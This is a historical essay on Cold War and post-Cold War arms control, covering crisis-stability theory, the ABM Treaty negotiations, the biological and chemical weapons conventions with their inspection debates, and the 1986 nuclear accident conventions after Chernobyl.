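In the summer of 1960, a group of academics and government advisers met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work out what arms control was for. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) lists the economist Thomas Schelling, the political scientist Morton Halperin, the mathematician Donald Brennan, Hans Bethe and Jerome Wiesner among the participants. That autumn, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences devoted an issue of its journal Dædalus, *Arms Control* (1960), to the subject. An enlarged version followed early in 1961. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) reports that its first printing of 20,000 copies sold out, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security* reports that President Kennedy later called the issue the "Bible" on the subject.

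The 1958 talks on surprise attack failed, but Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, attributed much of the recent change in thinking about arms control to the attention surprise attack had received. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and Halperin described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit the damage if war came anyway, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar in London, published *The Control of the Arms Race* the same year. He also wanted a stable balance between enemies, but warned that an agreement cannot bind governments that later want to upset that balance.

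### Why it can pay to strike first

The central idea is crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even when both expect war.

Suppose two enemies each keep 100 bombers, spread evenly across ten airfields. Each bomber carries one bomb, which has an 80 per cent chance of destroying everything at an airfield. An attacker sends two bombers to each airfield, using 20. Both miss a given airfield only 4 per cent of the time, so on average four of the victim's bombers survive, and the attacker has 80 left. If every remaining bomber can destroy one city, the side that strikes first loses about four cities, while the side that waits may lose 80.

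Suppose one government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is about to attack. If it waits, it will lose eight cities on average (10 per cent of 80), but if it strikes first, it will lose only four. It therefore does better to strike whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above 5 per cent. Its enemy can do the same calculation and so has more reason to be afraid, which makes an attack more likely.

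| Forces on each side | Cities lost after striking first | Cities lost if the enemy strikes first | Chance of attack above which striking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bombers at ten airfields | 4 | 80 | 5% |
| 50 bombers at the airfields, 50 missiles hidden at sea | 52 | 80 | 65% |
| The same, plus defences that stop 50 weapons | 2 | 30 | 7% |

Hiding half the weapons in submarines removes most of the incentive to strike first, because even a successful attack brings heavy retaliation. Missile defences restore that incentive because, although too weak to stop a full attack, they can stop most of the missiles a damaged enemy has left. Limiting defences removes most of the incentive again. If all the weapons were at sea, defences would not give either side a reason to strike first, but each side could respond to the other's interceptors by building more missiles.

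Survivable forces also reduce the danger of accidents. In The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961), Halperin described a country that suffers a nuclear explosion and knows it was an accident. The country may still have to attack, because its enemy will expect retaliation and may strike first. If both sides can survive an attack and retaliate later, neither has to decide in minutes.

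### Stability instead of disarmament

Halperin thought that invulnerable forces were probably a safer protection against war than total disarmament, which was still the official aim of the American and Soviet governments. He and Schelling thought that some weapons made war less likely, while disarmers regarded weapons themselves as the danger. The two also thought that a smaller force could be more dangerous than a larger one if it was easier to destroy.

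Cheating also matters less when both sides keep sizeable forces. A government that secretly keeps ten extra missiles gains little if each side has 100 hidden ones, but those ten could decide a war if both sides had agreed to give up all their missiles. An agreement to keep forces stable therefore needs less inspection than one to abolish them, which made it more promising after the disputes of 1946 and 1955.

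According to the theory, threatening an enemy's missiles made him more likely to fire them. This implied that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles or defend its own cities. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that most senior American officers thought the theory "odd".

Just before the Kennedy administration took office, the theory was at most an idea, the first degree of readiness. It could help officials choose between proposals, but it did not specify how many interceptors a country could have or who would count them.

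### Into the Kennedy administration

Several people from the summer study soon took jobs in Washington. Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Rowen went to the Pentagon, where Halperin followed in 1966. In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, giving arms control a permanent staff and a budget. Kennedy chose as its first director William Foster, who had led the American team at the surprise attack conference.

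On 16 January 1964 Foster suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries could forgo a major system for shooting down missiles. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes Dobrynin's memoirs, in which Foster put the cost of such a system at $15 to 20 billion or more. The Soviet Union had already begun building one around Moscow. Later that month, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. American scientists were therefore raising the subject with Soviet contacts at almost the same time as their government, not ahead of it.

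### The Soviet–American study group

A more regular channel opened that summer. A committee led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty used Ford Foundation money to arrange private meetings with Soviet scientists. His counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B* dates their first meeting to June 1964, although Adler gives 1965. Anti-missile systems were on the agenda, but Millionshchikov's paper for the meeting was called "The Most Rational Ways of Attaining General and Complete Disarmament".

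The two sides met again in Moscow in 1965 but had little contact after that. The group could do little to prepare the Soviet government for the summit at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. There, President Johnson and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin refused because he thought that defences protected people and that offensive missiles were the real problem.

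Kosygin's objection was reasonable, because in the example above defences cut the losses of a country struck first from 80 cities to 30. He was thinking about the damage in a war, while McNamara was also thinking about how likely a war was. Defences are worth having if they save more lives than they endanger by making war more likely, and nobody could measure how much more likely they made it.

Within months Moscow invited the American scientists back. In October, Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara that Kosygin had reportedly cleared the idea, and that private talks could start although official ones probably had to wait until after the 1968 election. Doty could not be sure how closely his Soviet contacts were connected to decision-makers. A note from the National Security Council (1967) called the Soviet response a sign of interest but added that it might be a "fishing expedition" before official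 talks.

The American record of the meeting, held in Moscow from 28 to 30 December, is in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967). Doty began with the theory, saying that each side needed a force that could retaliate after an attack but could not win by attacking first, and that general disarmament had not been a useful approach. Six months after Kosygin's refusal, the Soviet agenda already included ways of reducing missile defences "and keeping them thin".

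This looks like evidence that the Americans had persuaded their Soviet colleagues, but the Americans had also moved towards the Soviet view that offence and defence should be discussed together. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian, was pleased that they were now doing this, which he said they had not done at Udaipur. Wiesner agreed that the two belonged together and acknowledged that the Soviets had been saying so for some time.

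Pyotr Kapitza, the physicist who had left the Soviet bomb project in 1945, asked why the Americans worried about mobile Soviet missiles on land when they had long praised submarine missiles because an enemy could not destroy them. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist, replied that submarines were so large that each side could count the other's during construction, whereas mobile missiles on land were harder to see. The theory favored weapons that were hard to destroy, but to reach an agreement, each side also had to be able to count the other's weapons easily.

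The participants showed little sign of deep trust. Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet radio engineer, rejected the suggestion that Soviet defences had led the United States to put several warheads on each missile. The participants spent much of the second day on the Vietnam War, and Millionshchikov could not imagine an arms agreement while it continued. The group's access to government turned out to be better than Doty could have known. Henry Kissinger, one of the Americans, became President Nixon's national security adviser thirteen months later, and Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation to the official talks.

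### What the negotiators agreed

The Soviet Union agreed to talks in June 1968, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them until November 1969. Negotiators then took two and a half years to produce a treaty. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of land-based missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. Each country would use its own satellites and other instruments to verify the other's compliance.

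The treaty only partly fits the theory. A ban on nationwide defences follows directly from the theory, and defending missiles can make both sides safer because more missiles survive an attack. The theory does not justify defending a capital city in this way. The Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow, and the United States was building its own near its missiles, so the terms let each side keep what it had built or begun. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), an American paper written for the summit, predicted that critics would complain of a "useless Washington defense that no one wants".

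The most serious omission was missiles with several warheads. If one missile can destroy more than one enemy missile in its silo, striking first becomes an advantage again, even without defences. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but left both countries free to add warheads. At the Moscow meeting Ruina had warned that an opponent might see these missiles as first-strike weapons. The United States was already deploying them by the time of the treaty and did not want to give them up.

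### Did the theory produce the treaty?

Adler argues that a group of American experts developed arms control ideas that the US government chose as the basis for negotiation, and that these ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and finally entered the treaty. In Haas's terms the group was an epistemic community, although its members disagreed about whether weapons cause conflict or merely reflect it. In Adler's account, the American community was essential, and contacts such as Doty's group helped carry its ideas to Moscow. If he is right, an expert network can be influential even when most of its trusted members are on one side.

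Schelling made a similar claim in Congress in 1969, when he said that concern about vulnerable forces had become the main test for designing an arms agreement with the Soviet Union. He contrasted this with earlier "fantasy and pretense" about disarmament. He was describing the success of his own ideas, but he partly credited technological progress.

The cost of the defences is a simpler but incomplete explanation for the treaty. Both governments stood to save billions, and Wiesner told the Soviets that it would be easier to stop something that had not yet started. But a government that found defences too expensive could have stopped building them without a promise from its rival. A treaty was useful because each government feared that the other's defences might work well enough to matter. Governments could have been this cautious without Schelling's theory, though it gave officials a clear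 way to explain their caution.

Scientists also doubted that the defences would work, some of them before arms control theory existed. Adler quotes Wiesner, who directed the staff of a 1957 government study and concluded that nothing could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, estimated in 1969 that 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke publicly on the subject opposed it. But the founders of arms control theory disagreed about missile defence. Brennan, who had edited one of the theory's main books, became a prominent supporter. The theory alone therefore did not settle the question, and the technical doubts probably did much to build opposition in Congress, where Nixon's system survived a 1969 Senate vote by the narrowest possible margin.

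The military balance best explains the timing. At the end of 1967, Doty said that American missile numbers were level and Soviet numbers were rising fast. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. A government that has caught up can accept limits without making its inferiority permanent. Moscow also had reason to fear American technology. The Johnson administration had decided in 1967 to build a light missile defence, and the National Security Archive describes the Soviet government as working hard to avoid a race in such systems. Adler himself acknowledges several such motives, including the wish to make parity official and to move money to civilian uses.

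CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) finds that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely when governments take a long view, are not preoccupied with who gains more, and would find it hard to hide cheating. Cheating on the ABM Treaty would have been hard to hide because a nationwide missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build and that satellites could see.

There is little evidence that Soviet planners accepted the theory. In the early 1960s analysts at RAND found that they seemed uninterested in it, and the Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow after 1972. Some Western scholars saw signs of a shift after the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet military writers debated a change of doctrine in 1964 and 1965, but Doty's group held its first meetings in the same years, so it is unclear from the dates whether the Americans influenced that debate.

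Adler's argument is more convincing about the American position than about the Soviet one. Arms control theory helps explain why Washington asked for limits on defences first, a request most governments would have found strange in 1955, but not why Moscow refused in 1967 and signed in 1972. The Soviet missile defence system around Moscow had also grown over several years rather than appearing as a single shock, and the negotiators had time to write a treaty that nobody had drafted in advance.

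Moscow later became more attached to the ABM Treaty. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2000) recounts that when Moscow signed the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons in 1991, it declared that the reductions depended on compliance with the ABM Treaty. By then President Reagan had proposed a vast American missile defence that the Soviet Union could hardly afford to match, so Moscow may have valued the treaty more out of weakness than because of arms control theory. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller powers.

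## The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspectorate to check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, required governments to let international inspectors into their chemical plants. A draft of each treaty existed before political conditions allowed governments to sign. Diplomats took just over two years to get from a British draft to the final text on biological weapons, and more than eight years from an American draft to the final text on chemical weapons.

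The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. Bernauer (1990) notes in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that some 40 countries also attached reservations, many of which kept the right to answer a chemical attack in kind. For most countries, the Protocol was therefore only a promise not to use such weapons first.

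### Splitting biological from chemical weapons

Diplomats had long treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. On 6 August 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons and gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a short working paper on microbiological warfare, listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. On 10 July 1969 the British minister Fred Mulley tabled a full draft. According to *Chemical and Biological Warfare* in Hansard, the British parliamentary record, it would have banned the production and possession of biological weapons as well as their use. British officials had turned the proposal into a text in treaty language, the third degree of readiness, before either superpower had decided to support it.

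The draft did not provide for laboratory inspections. In Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*, a minister explained that inspection would have to be "so intrusive as to be politically unacceptable to many states". The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, so inspectors would have had to examine much ordinary medical research.

Western officials also argued that inspection mattered less for biological weapons, because no commander could predict their effects and a secret stockpile would bring little advantage. They thought chemical weapons were more useful in battle and so needed stricter checks. Bernauer is sceptical of this argument, because the armed forces also wanted to keep their chemical weapons.

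The Soviet Union and its allies opposed the split and proposed a treaty covering both kinds of weapon. Many non-aligned countries also opposed the split, and many governments feared that a chemical ban would never follow. In July 1969 the chief American negotiator, James Leonard, said "we are not clear in our own minds" whether a separate treaty was desirable, according to CBW Events.

### Nixon's renunciation

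The United States had a large biological weapons programme at the time. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) lists two lethal bacteria, three agents meant to make enemy soldiers ill, two crop diseases and two toxins (poisons produced by living organisms). Under American doctrine, the lethal weapons were for deterring a biological attack or responding to one.

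On 30 April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected criticism of the programme to grow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, collects the papers that followed. The president's science advisers recommended that the United States stop all offensive work and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and was now Nixon's science adviser, passed their findings to Kissinger in October. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, gave him studies arguing that biological weapons were risky and of little use. By November the State Department supported Laird's view that the country should keep only defensive research and guard against technological surprise.

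On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally and ordered plans for destroying the stockpile. He kept chemical weapons but promised not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. He also associated the United States with the British draft convention (Office of the Historian, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*). In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, and by the end of April Britain had agreed that its draft should cover them too (Hansard, *Biological Weapons Toxins*).

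The Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary of Tucker and Mahan's study (2013) attributes the decision to a mix of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Nixon saw a political benefit. The next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved this.

### Was there a shock?

In March 1968 more than 6,000 sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the army had been testing nerve agent. American forces were also using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Critics cited both in 1969, and Laird asked for a review amid this criticism. But these events involved chemicals, and no sudden biological event frightened the two governments.

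The sheep deaths came five months before the British working paper, so if they count as the shock, nobody had a separate biological treaty ready at the time. That would be only weak evidence against the claim that a ready proposal is necessary, because governments then had three and a half years to finish a treaty, and the treaty did not cover nerve agents.

Several years of criticism led to a review, and Nixon's decision opened the policy window. By then Britain had drafted a treaty that Washington could endorse at once. Nixon could have destroyed American weapons without the draft, but it helped him turn a national decision into an international proposal. Meselson and DuBridge had access in Washington, but there is no sign that a network of scientists changed the Soviet government's position.

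### A treaty without inspectors

In March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies agreed to a separate treaty on biological weapons. Their reasons are uncertain, but the draft did not require them to admit inspectors, so they gave up little by accepting it. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted texts identical except for their titles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*. Negotiations ended in September, and the convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

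The final treaty kept only part of the British proposal. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces Article VII, under which members promise to help a country endangered by a violation, to the British paper of 1968. Negotiators dropped the promise at one point and restored it just before the talks ended. They left out a separate ban on use because the Geneva Protocol already contained one. Britain had also wanted the UN Secretary-General to be able to investigate complaints of use quickly, but the final text sent complaints to the Security Council, where either superpower could veto an inquiry.

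The Soviet Union then broke the treaty with a programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat sold on the black market. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued despite the treaty.

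The argument that biological weapons were too unpredictable to be worth hiding was flawed because it rested on a Western judgement of their military value, which the Soviet leadership did not share. Wampler suggests that American secrecy also fed Soviet suspicion. The CIA kept a small stock of agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order, and a Senate committee exposed this in 1975. The revelation came too late to explain why Moscow had expanded its programme, but it may have helped Soviet officials justify continuing it.

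Scientists who trusted one another still needed inspections. After talking to Soviet doctors in the 1980s, Matthew Meselson found it plausible that infected meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, as the Soviet government claimed. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military plant.

Insisting on inspectors in 1971 would probably have prevented a treaty, because the Soviet Union rejected this kind of foreign inspection until the 1980s. The convention still established a rule that governments could later accuse Moscow of breaking. But Mathews recalls in *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group* that several countries regretted the convention's omissions as soon as the talks closed.

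### How the rolling text worked

The biological convention committed its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. During the 1970s the Soviet bloc, Japan and Britain each proposed a treaty. The Soviet bloc's 1972 draft copied the biological convention and had almost no international verification. Most Western governments would not accept such weak verification a second time.

The talks took place in what became the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent forum in Geneva with 40 members by the 1980s. It decided everything by consensus, so any member could block a treaty. In 1984 its chemical weapons committee began keeping a "rolling text", a draft treaty that delegates updated at the end of each session. This was a standing text, a draft that a permanent forum keeps under negotiation, with disputed passages marked, until governments are politically able to finish it.

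A new provision usually went through several stages:

1. A working group discussed it in an informal paper that committed nobody.
2. If everyone agreed that the work was worth keeping, the committee put it in Appendix II of its annual report, as a basis for further discussion.
3. When the provision was more mature, the committee moved it into Appendix I, the draft treaty itself.
4. Delegates put brackets around competing proposals or words that somebody opposed, and recorded reservations in footnotes.

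Western governments wanted each country to reveal the location of its chemical weapons within 30 days of the treaty taking effect. The Soviet bloc wanted countries to wait until just before they destroyed the weapons. A simplified article, with the competing options in brackets, might have read: "Each party shall declare the location of its chemical weapons [within a month] [shortly before destroying them]." Delegates could then work on how to destroy the weapons without first settling when to declare them. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted early declaration, and only France still openly disagreed.

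The method preserved agreements when diplomats moved to other posts or relations worsened, and it let each government see exactly what remained in dispute. But the text was not binding, and the committee's mandate did not allow it to do the final drafting. Most delegations wanted to remove this restriction, but the United States was the main opponent.

### Inspections at 48 hours' notice

The rolling text took its structure from a draft that the United States submitted in April 1984. The draft's most important proposal was the challenge inspection, in which one country asks inspectors to visit a site where it suspects a violation. For military and other government sites, the inspected country would get 48 hours' notice and could not refuse. It could refuse inspections of other premises, partly because the US Constitution protects private property against unreasonable searches.

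The Soviet Union rejected this as too intrusive and objected that it treated state and private industry differently. In 1982 it had agreed to let foreigners inspect the destruction of stockpiles, but not to let them look for secret weapons elsewhere. In 1984 and 1985 negotiators settled little beyond the structure of the treaty.

The Soviet position changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In 1987 Moscow admitted that it had chemical weapons, said it had stopped making them and accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. That October it showed standard items from its arsenal to representatives of 51 countries at Shikhany, a military site. Bernauer attributes the change mainly to developments inside the Soviet bloc and calls the result a major step forward.

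The United States found its offer of inspection "anytime, anywhere" harder to maintain once the Soviet Union accepted it. Cooper (1990), a British technical adviser at the talks, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that negotiators had first imagined challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort, and that agreeing on their scope was particularly difficult. Governments had military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and negotiators eventually let an inspected country shield them while it showed inspectors enough to answer the accusation.

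### Halabja and the Paris conference

Meanwhile, Iraq was using poison gas in its war with Iran. In 1984 a UN team confirmed attacks with mustard gas and a nerve agent, but did not name the country responsible. According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, an account by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), the UN findings gave the talks new impetus that year. Iraq continued the attacks, and by 1987 its victims increasingly included civilians. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas and killed several thousand people.

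The attacks led governments to act outside the treaty talks. Western governments began coordinating export controls on chemicals that a country could use to make weapons. The UN General Assembly, which had been divided over investigations by the Secretary-General, supported them by consensus in 1987. In August 1988 the Security Council threatened to consider sanctions if anyone used chemical weapons again. These measures were simpler than a disarmament treaty, and governments could adopt them without agreeing on how to inspect each other's factories.

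In January 1989, 149 countries met in Paris at President Reagan's suggestion. They condemned the use of chemical weapons and called for an early treaty, but they had agreed beforehand not to put Iraq on trial. Some Arab governments said they could not give up chemical weapons while Israel had nuclear ones. Eleven countries joined the Geneva Protocol at the time of the conference, and many declared for the first time that they had no chemical weapons.

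The effect was smaller in Geneva. The committee increased its working groups from three to five, but Bernauer reports no significant progress in the first part of the 1989 session and none on any major political issue by the end of the year. Halabja gave governments a strong reason to finish the treaty, and they had a detailed draft, but they did not sign the treaty until more than four years later.

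The attacks could also encourage countries to arm. Iraq had escaped punishment, and in 1987 Iranian officials hinted that Iran might make chemical weapons, although the country later renounced the option. A government that feared a neighbour like Iraq had reason to want a treaty, and to want a chemical stockpile until the treaty took effect.

### Practice at chemical plants

The negotiators used these years to test their inspection rules. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) had found it very hard to estimate what resources an inspectorate would need without trial inspections at real facilities. In 1988 the conference decided to encourage countries to hold such trials. Lewis's *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (1989) reports that by March 1989 the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had held mock inspections at their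 own chemical plants. East Germany tried a challenge inspection at a chemical plant and described it in its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990).

In 1988 Finland gave the Conference on Disarmament the thirteenth report in its series on how to take and analyse samples. The trial inspections also helped negotiators address the risk that an inspector checking a plant's records would learn how a company makes a profitable product. IAI, an Italian research institute, drew on the trials to examine the treaty's rules on confidential information, which negotiators had put in a separate annex in 1989.

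These trials brought much of the text to the fourth degree of readiness, in which people have tested the verification. The trials tested routine inspections more thoroughly than challenge inspections, and most countries had inspected their own facilities. A national team could show that the procedures worked in a factory, but not that a rival would believe the results. In September 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union partly addressed this by agreeing to exchange data on their stockpiles and later inspect some of each other's sites.

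Chemical companies had to accept the inspections too. In October 1987 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 per cent of American chemicals, endorsed the treaty but asked for protection of business secrets. In September 1989 industry representatives from around the world met officials from 66 countries in Canberra and jointly promised to help conclude a ban. Bernauer explains that industry became interested only after 1986, when the treaty suddenly seemed possible. Industry's support was therefore partly a result of political progress, but that support removed opponents who might have blocked ratification later.

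The Pugwash network of scientists had a study group on chemical warfare that had been meeting since at least the 1970s, well before Iraq's attacks. In the 1980s it gave diplomats and company experts a private place to discuss inspection. The group had long experience and access to the negotiators, so it comes closer to a ready expert network than anything behind the biological convention. But there is little evidence that it caused the Soviet Union to change its position on inspection. It probably did more to solve practical problems once governments wanted them solved.

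### From the Gulf War to the final draft

By 1990 US conditions had become a major obstacle to a chemical weapons treaty. President George H. W. Bush had proposed in September 1989 that the United States destroy 98 per cent of its stockpile within eight years of the treaty taking effect. It would keep the last 2 per cent, probably 500 to 800 tons, until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. The United States also wanted to keep the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Other governments had little reason to give up their whole stockpiles while the United States kept part of its own.

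In January and February 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Coalition soldiers had prepared for gas attacks, but Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against them. In May, Bush dropped both conditions. He promised to destroy all American stocks unconditionally and to give up chemical retaliation once the treaty took effect, according to GAO (1991), the investigative office of the US Congress.

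The Gulf War may have influenced Bush, though it probably affected the timing of his decision more than its direction. Iraq had shown why the spread of chemical weapons was dangerous, and the coalition had won without using any. The end of the Cold War had also removed the main purpose of the American stockpile, which was to deter a Soviet chemical attack in Europe. In June 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks without waiting for the wider treaty.

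| Period | Attacks and wars | American and Soviet politics | Progress on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | UN team confirms gas attacks in Iran | American draft, Soviet resistance to inspection | Structure agreed, but little else |
| 1986–87 | Attacks continue | Moscow accepts intrusive inspection | Major advances on verification |
| 1988–89 | Halabja, followed by the Paris conference | More joint proposals, but Washington sets conditions | Better procedures, no major political issue settled |
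| 1991–92 | Gulf War and its aftermath | Washington drops its conditions | Text completed |

The largest advances followed changes in Soviet or American policy, while the attack on Halabja produced no comparable change in the draft. A war and a major concession came close together only in 1991. A 1992 paper submitted to the Conference on Disarmament noted that real urgency had developed only since the previous year, so either the war or the concession could have caused it.

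By then most of the text existed. In 1992 the German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, replaced the remaining disputed passages with compromises in a chairman's draft. The committee issued its final *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) on 26 August, fifteen months after Bush's announcement. Governments could hardly have written and tested rules for a worldwide chemical industry in that time. Preparation therefore made a fast and detailed agreement possible, though it had not been enough to produce one in 1988.

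The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and took effect in 1997. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. This makes it easier to start than an inspection under the nuclear test ban treaty, which requires approval from a majority of that treaty's own executive council.

Governments then tried the same method on biological weapons. In the 1990s they began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the 1972 convention, using a rolling text. By 2001 the text still had around 1,400 brackets, according to the Acronym Institute, and the chairman offered a compromise text, much as von Wagner had. The United States rejected the protocol that July. Wampler reports that the United States doubted inspectors could verify compliance and worried about exposing defensive research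 and business secrets.

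## The nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl

On 26 September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, governments meeting in Vienna adopted two treaties. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to warn others if radioactive material from an accident may reach them. The Convention on Assistance sets the terms on which countries help one another. Few treaties have followed a shock so quickly, and officials had published guidelines on both subjects before the accident.

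### After Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 alarmed people abroad. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and anti-nuclear protesters demonstrated in West Germany, according to an essay in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy. But the reactor released very little radioactive material, and none of it harmed people abroad. The United States could correct the faults by changing its own rules and operator training, and other countries could copy those changes without a treaty. From 1982 the IAEA sent teams to review safety at nuclear plants, but only when the host country invited them.

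The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the draft conventions and a record of the last drafting session. In that session, the Austrian expert recalled asking the agency in 1979 to pay more attention to cross-border effects. The American expert said that his government had made a proposal in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready for such treaties until the few months before the session.

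The agency's Board of Governors chose a weaker measure and asked experts to write voluntary guidelines. Experts from 22 countries drafted the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) in five days in April 1983. A group from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in May 1984 and drafted the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Neither document mentions Three Mile Island, so the evidence that the accident led to them is mostly their timing.

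The idea of mutual assistance was also older than Chernobyl. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces it to an IAEA plan of 1959 and an agreement among the Nordic countries in 1963. In 1967 the agency circulated model agreements that countries could sign with their neighbours. A text on assistance therefore existed in treaty language, the third degree of readiness, before Three Mile Island. Governments did not turn it into a general treaty after that accident because it had given them little reason to.

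### From guidelines to treaties

The conventions follow the guidelines closely. Under the guidelines, neighbours should report a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the notification convention uses almost the same words. The assistance convention covers nearly all the subjects in the assistance guidelines, in much the same order, and its preamble refers to the agency's work on those guidelines.

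| Subject | Guidelines | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to warn | Neighbouring countries that have made an arrangement | Every country that is or may be physically affected, and the IAEA |
| What to report | The time and nature of the accident, the release, the weather, protective measures and radiation readings | The same, in slightly more detail |
| Cost of help | The country that asks for help pays, unless both agree otherwise | The helper may charge or offer help free, and should consider the needs of poorer countries |
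| Damage caused by helpers | The country that asks for help takes responsibility | The same, but a country may opt out |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country may opt out |
| Joint emergency plans | Recommended, with regular exercises | Not required |

Just before the Chernobyl accident, the assistance guidelines were close to the third degree of readiness. They were written as numbered provisions that two governments could adopt during an emergency, and many needed little more than a change from "should" to "shall" to become binding. The reporting guidelines were at the second degree, a worked-out design, because they advised neighbouring states on what to include in their own agreements.

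Governments dropped some of the more demanding advice. The reporting guidelines had suggested that if a plant's operator alerted the local authorities, and the emergency planning zone extended into a neighbouring country, that country should be told at once. The convention has no such rule. Argentina's expert complained that the draft also left out the guidelines on joint planning. Iran had proposed mentioning advance planning for emergencies, but withdrew the proposal when the American expert objected.

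### Four weeks in Vienna

Chernobyl's fallout spread across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected high radiation on 28 April, two days after the explosion. In early May, Australia proposed negotiations on accident notification and emergency assistance. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system for the safe development of nuclear power, and a week later the IAEA's board decided to have the agreements drafted.

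Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. A Dutch ambassador, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, chaired the meeting. All five recognised nuclear powers took part, as did India, Israel, Iran and Iraq. The agency's staff had prepared working drafts of both agreements.

The main dispute was over accidents with nuclear weapons. Most delegations wanted a duty to report any nuclear accident, whatever its source, but two of the five nuclear powers resisted. One was the United States, which cited national security and argued that weapons accidents were not a large enough danger to the public. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report.

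The experts settled the dispute on the last day by adding Article 3, which says that countries "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. The American expert explained that until the day before, he had been instructed to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. At the adoption session in September, the five nuclear powers declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. The compulsory notification rules do cover military reactors, because Article 1 applies to any reactor "wherever located".

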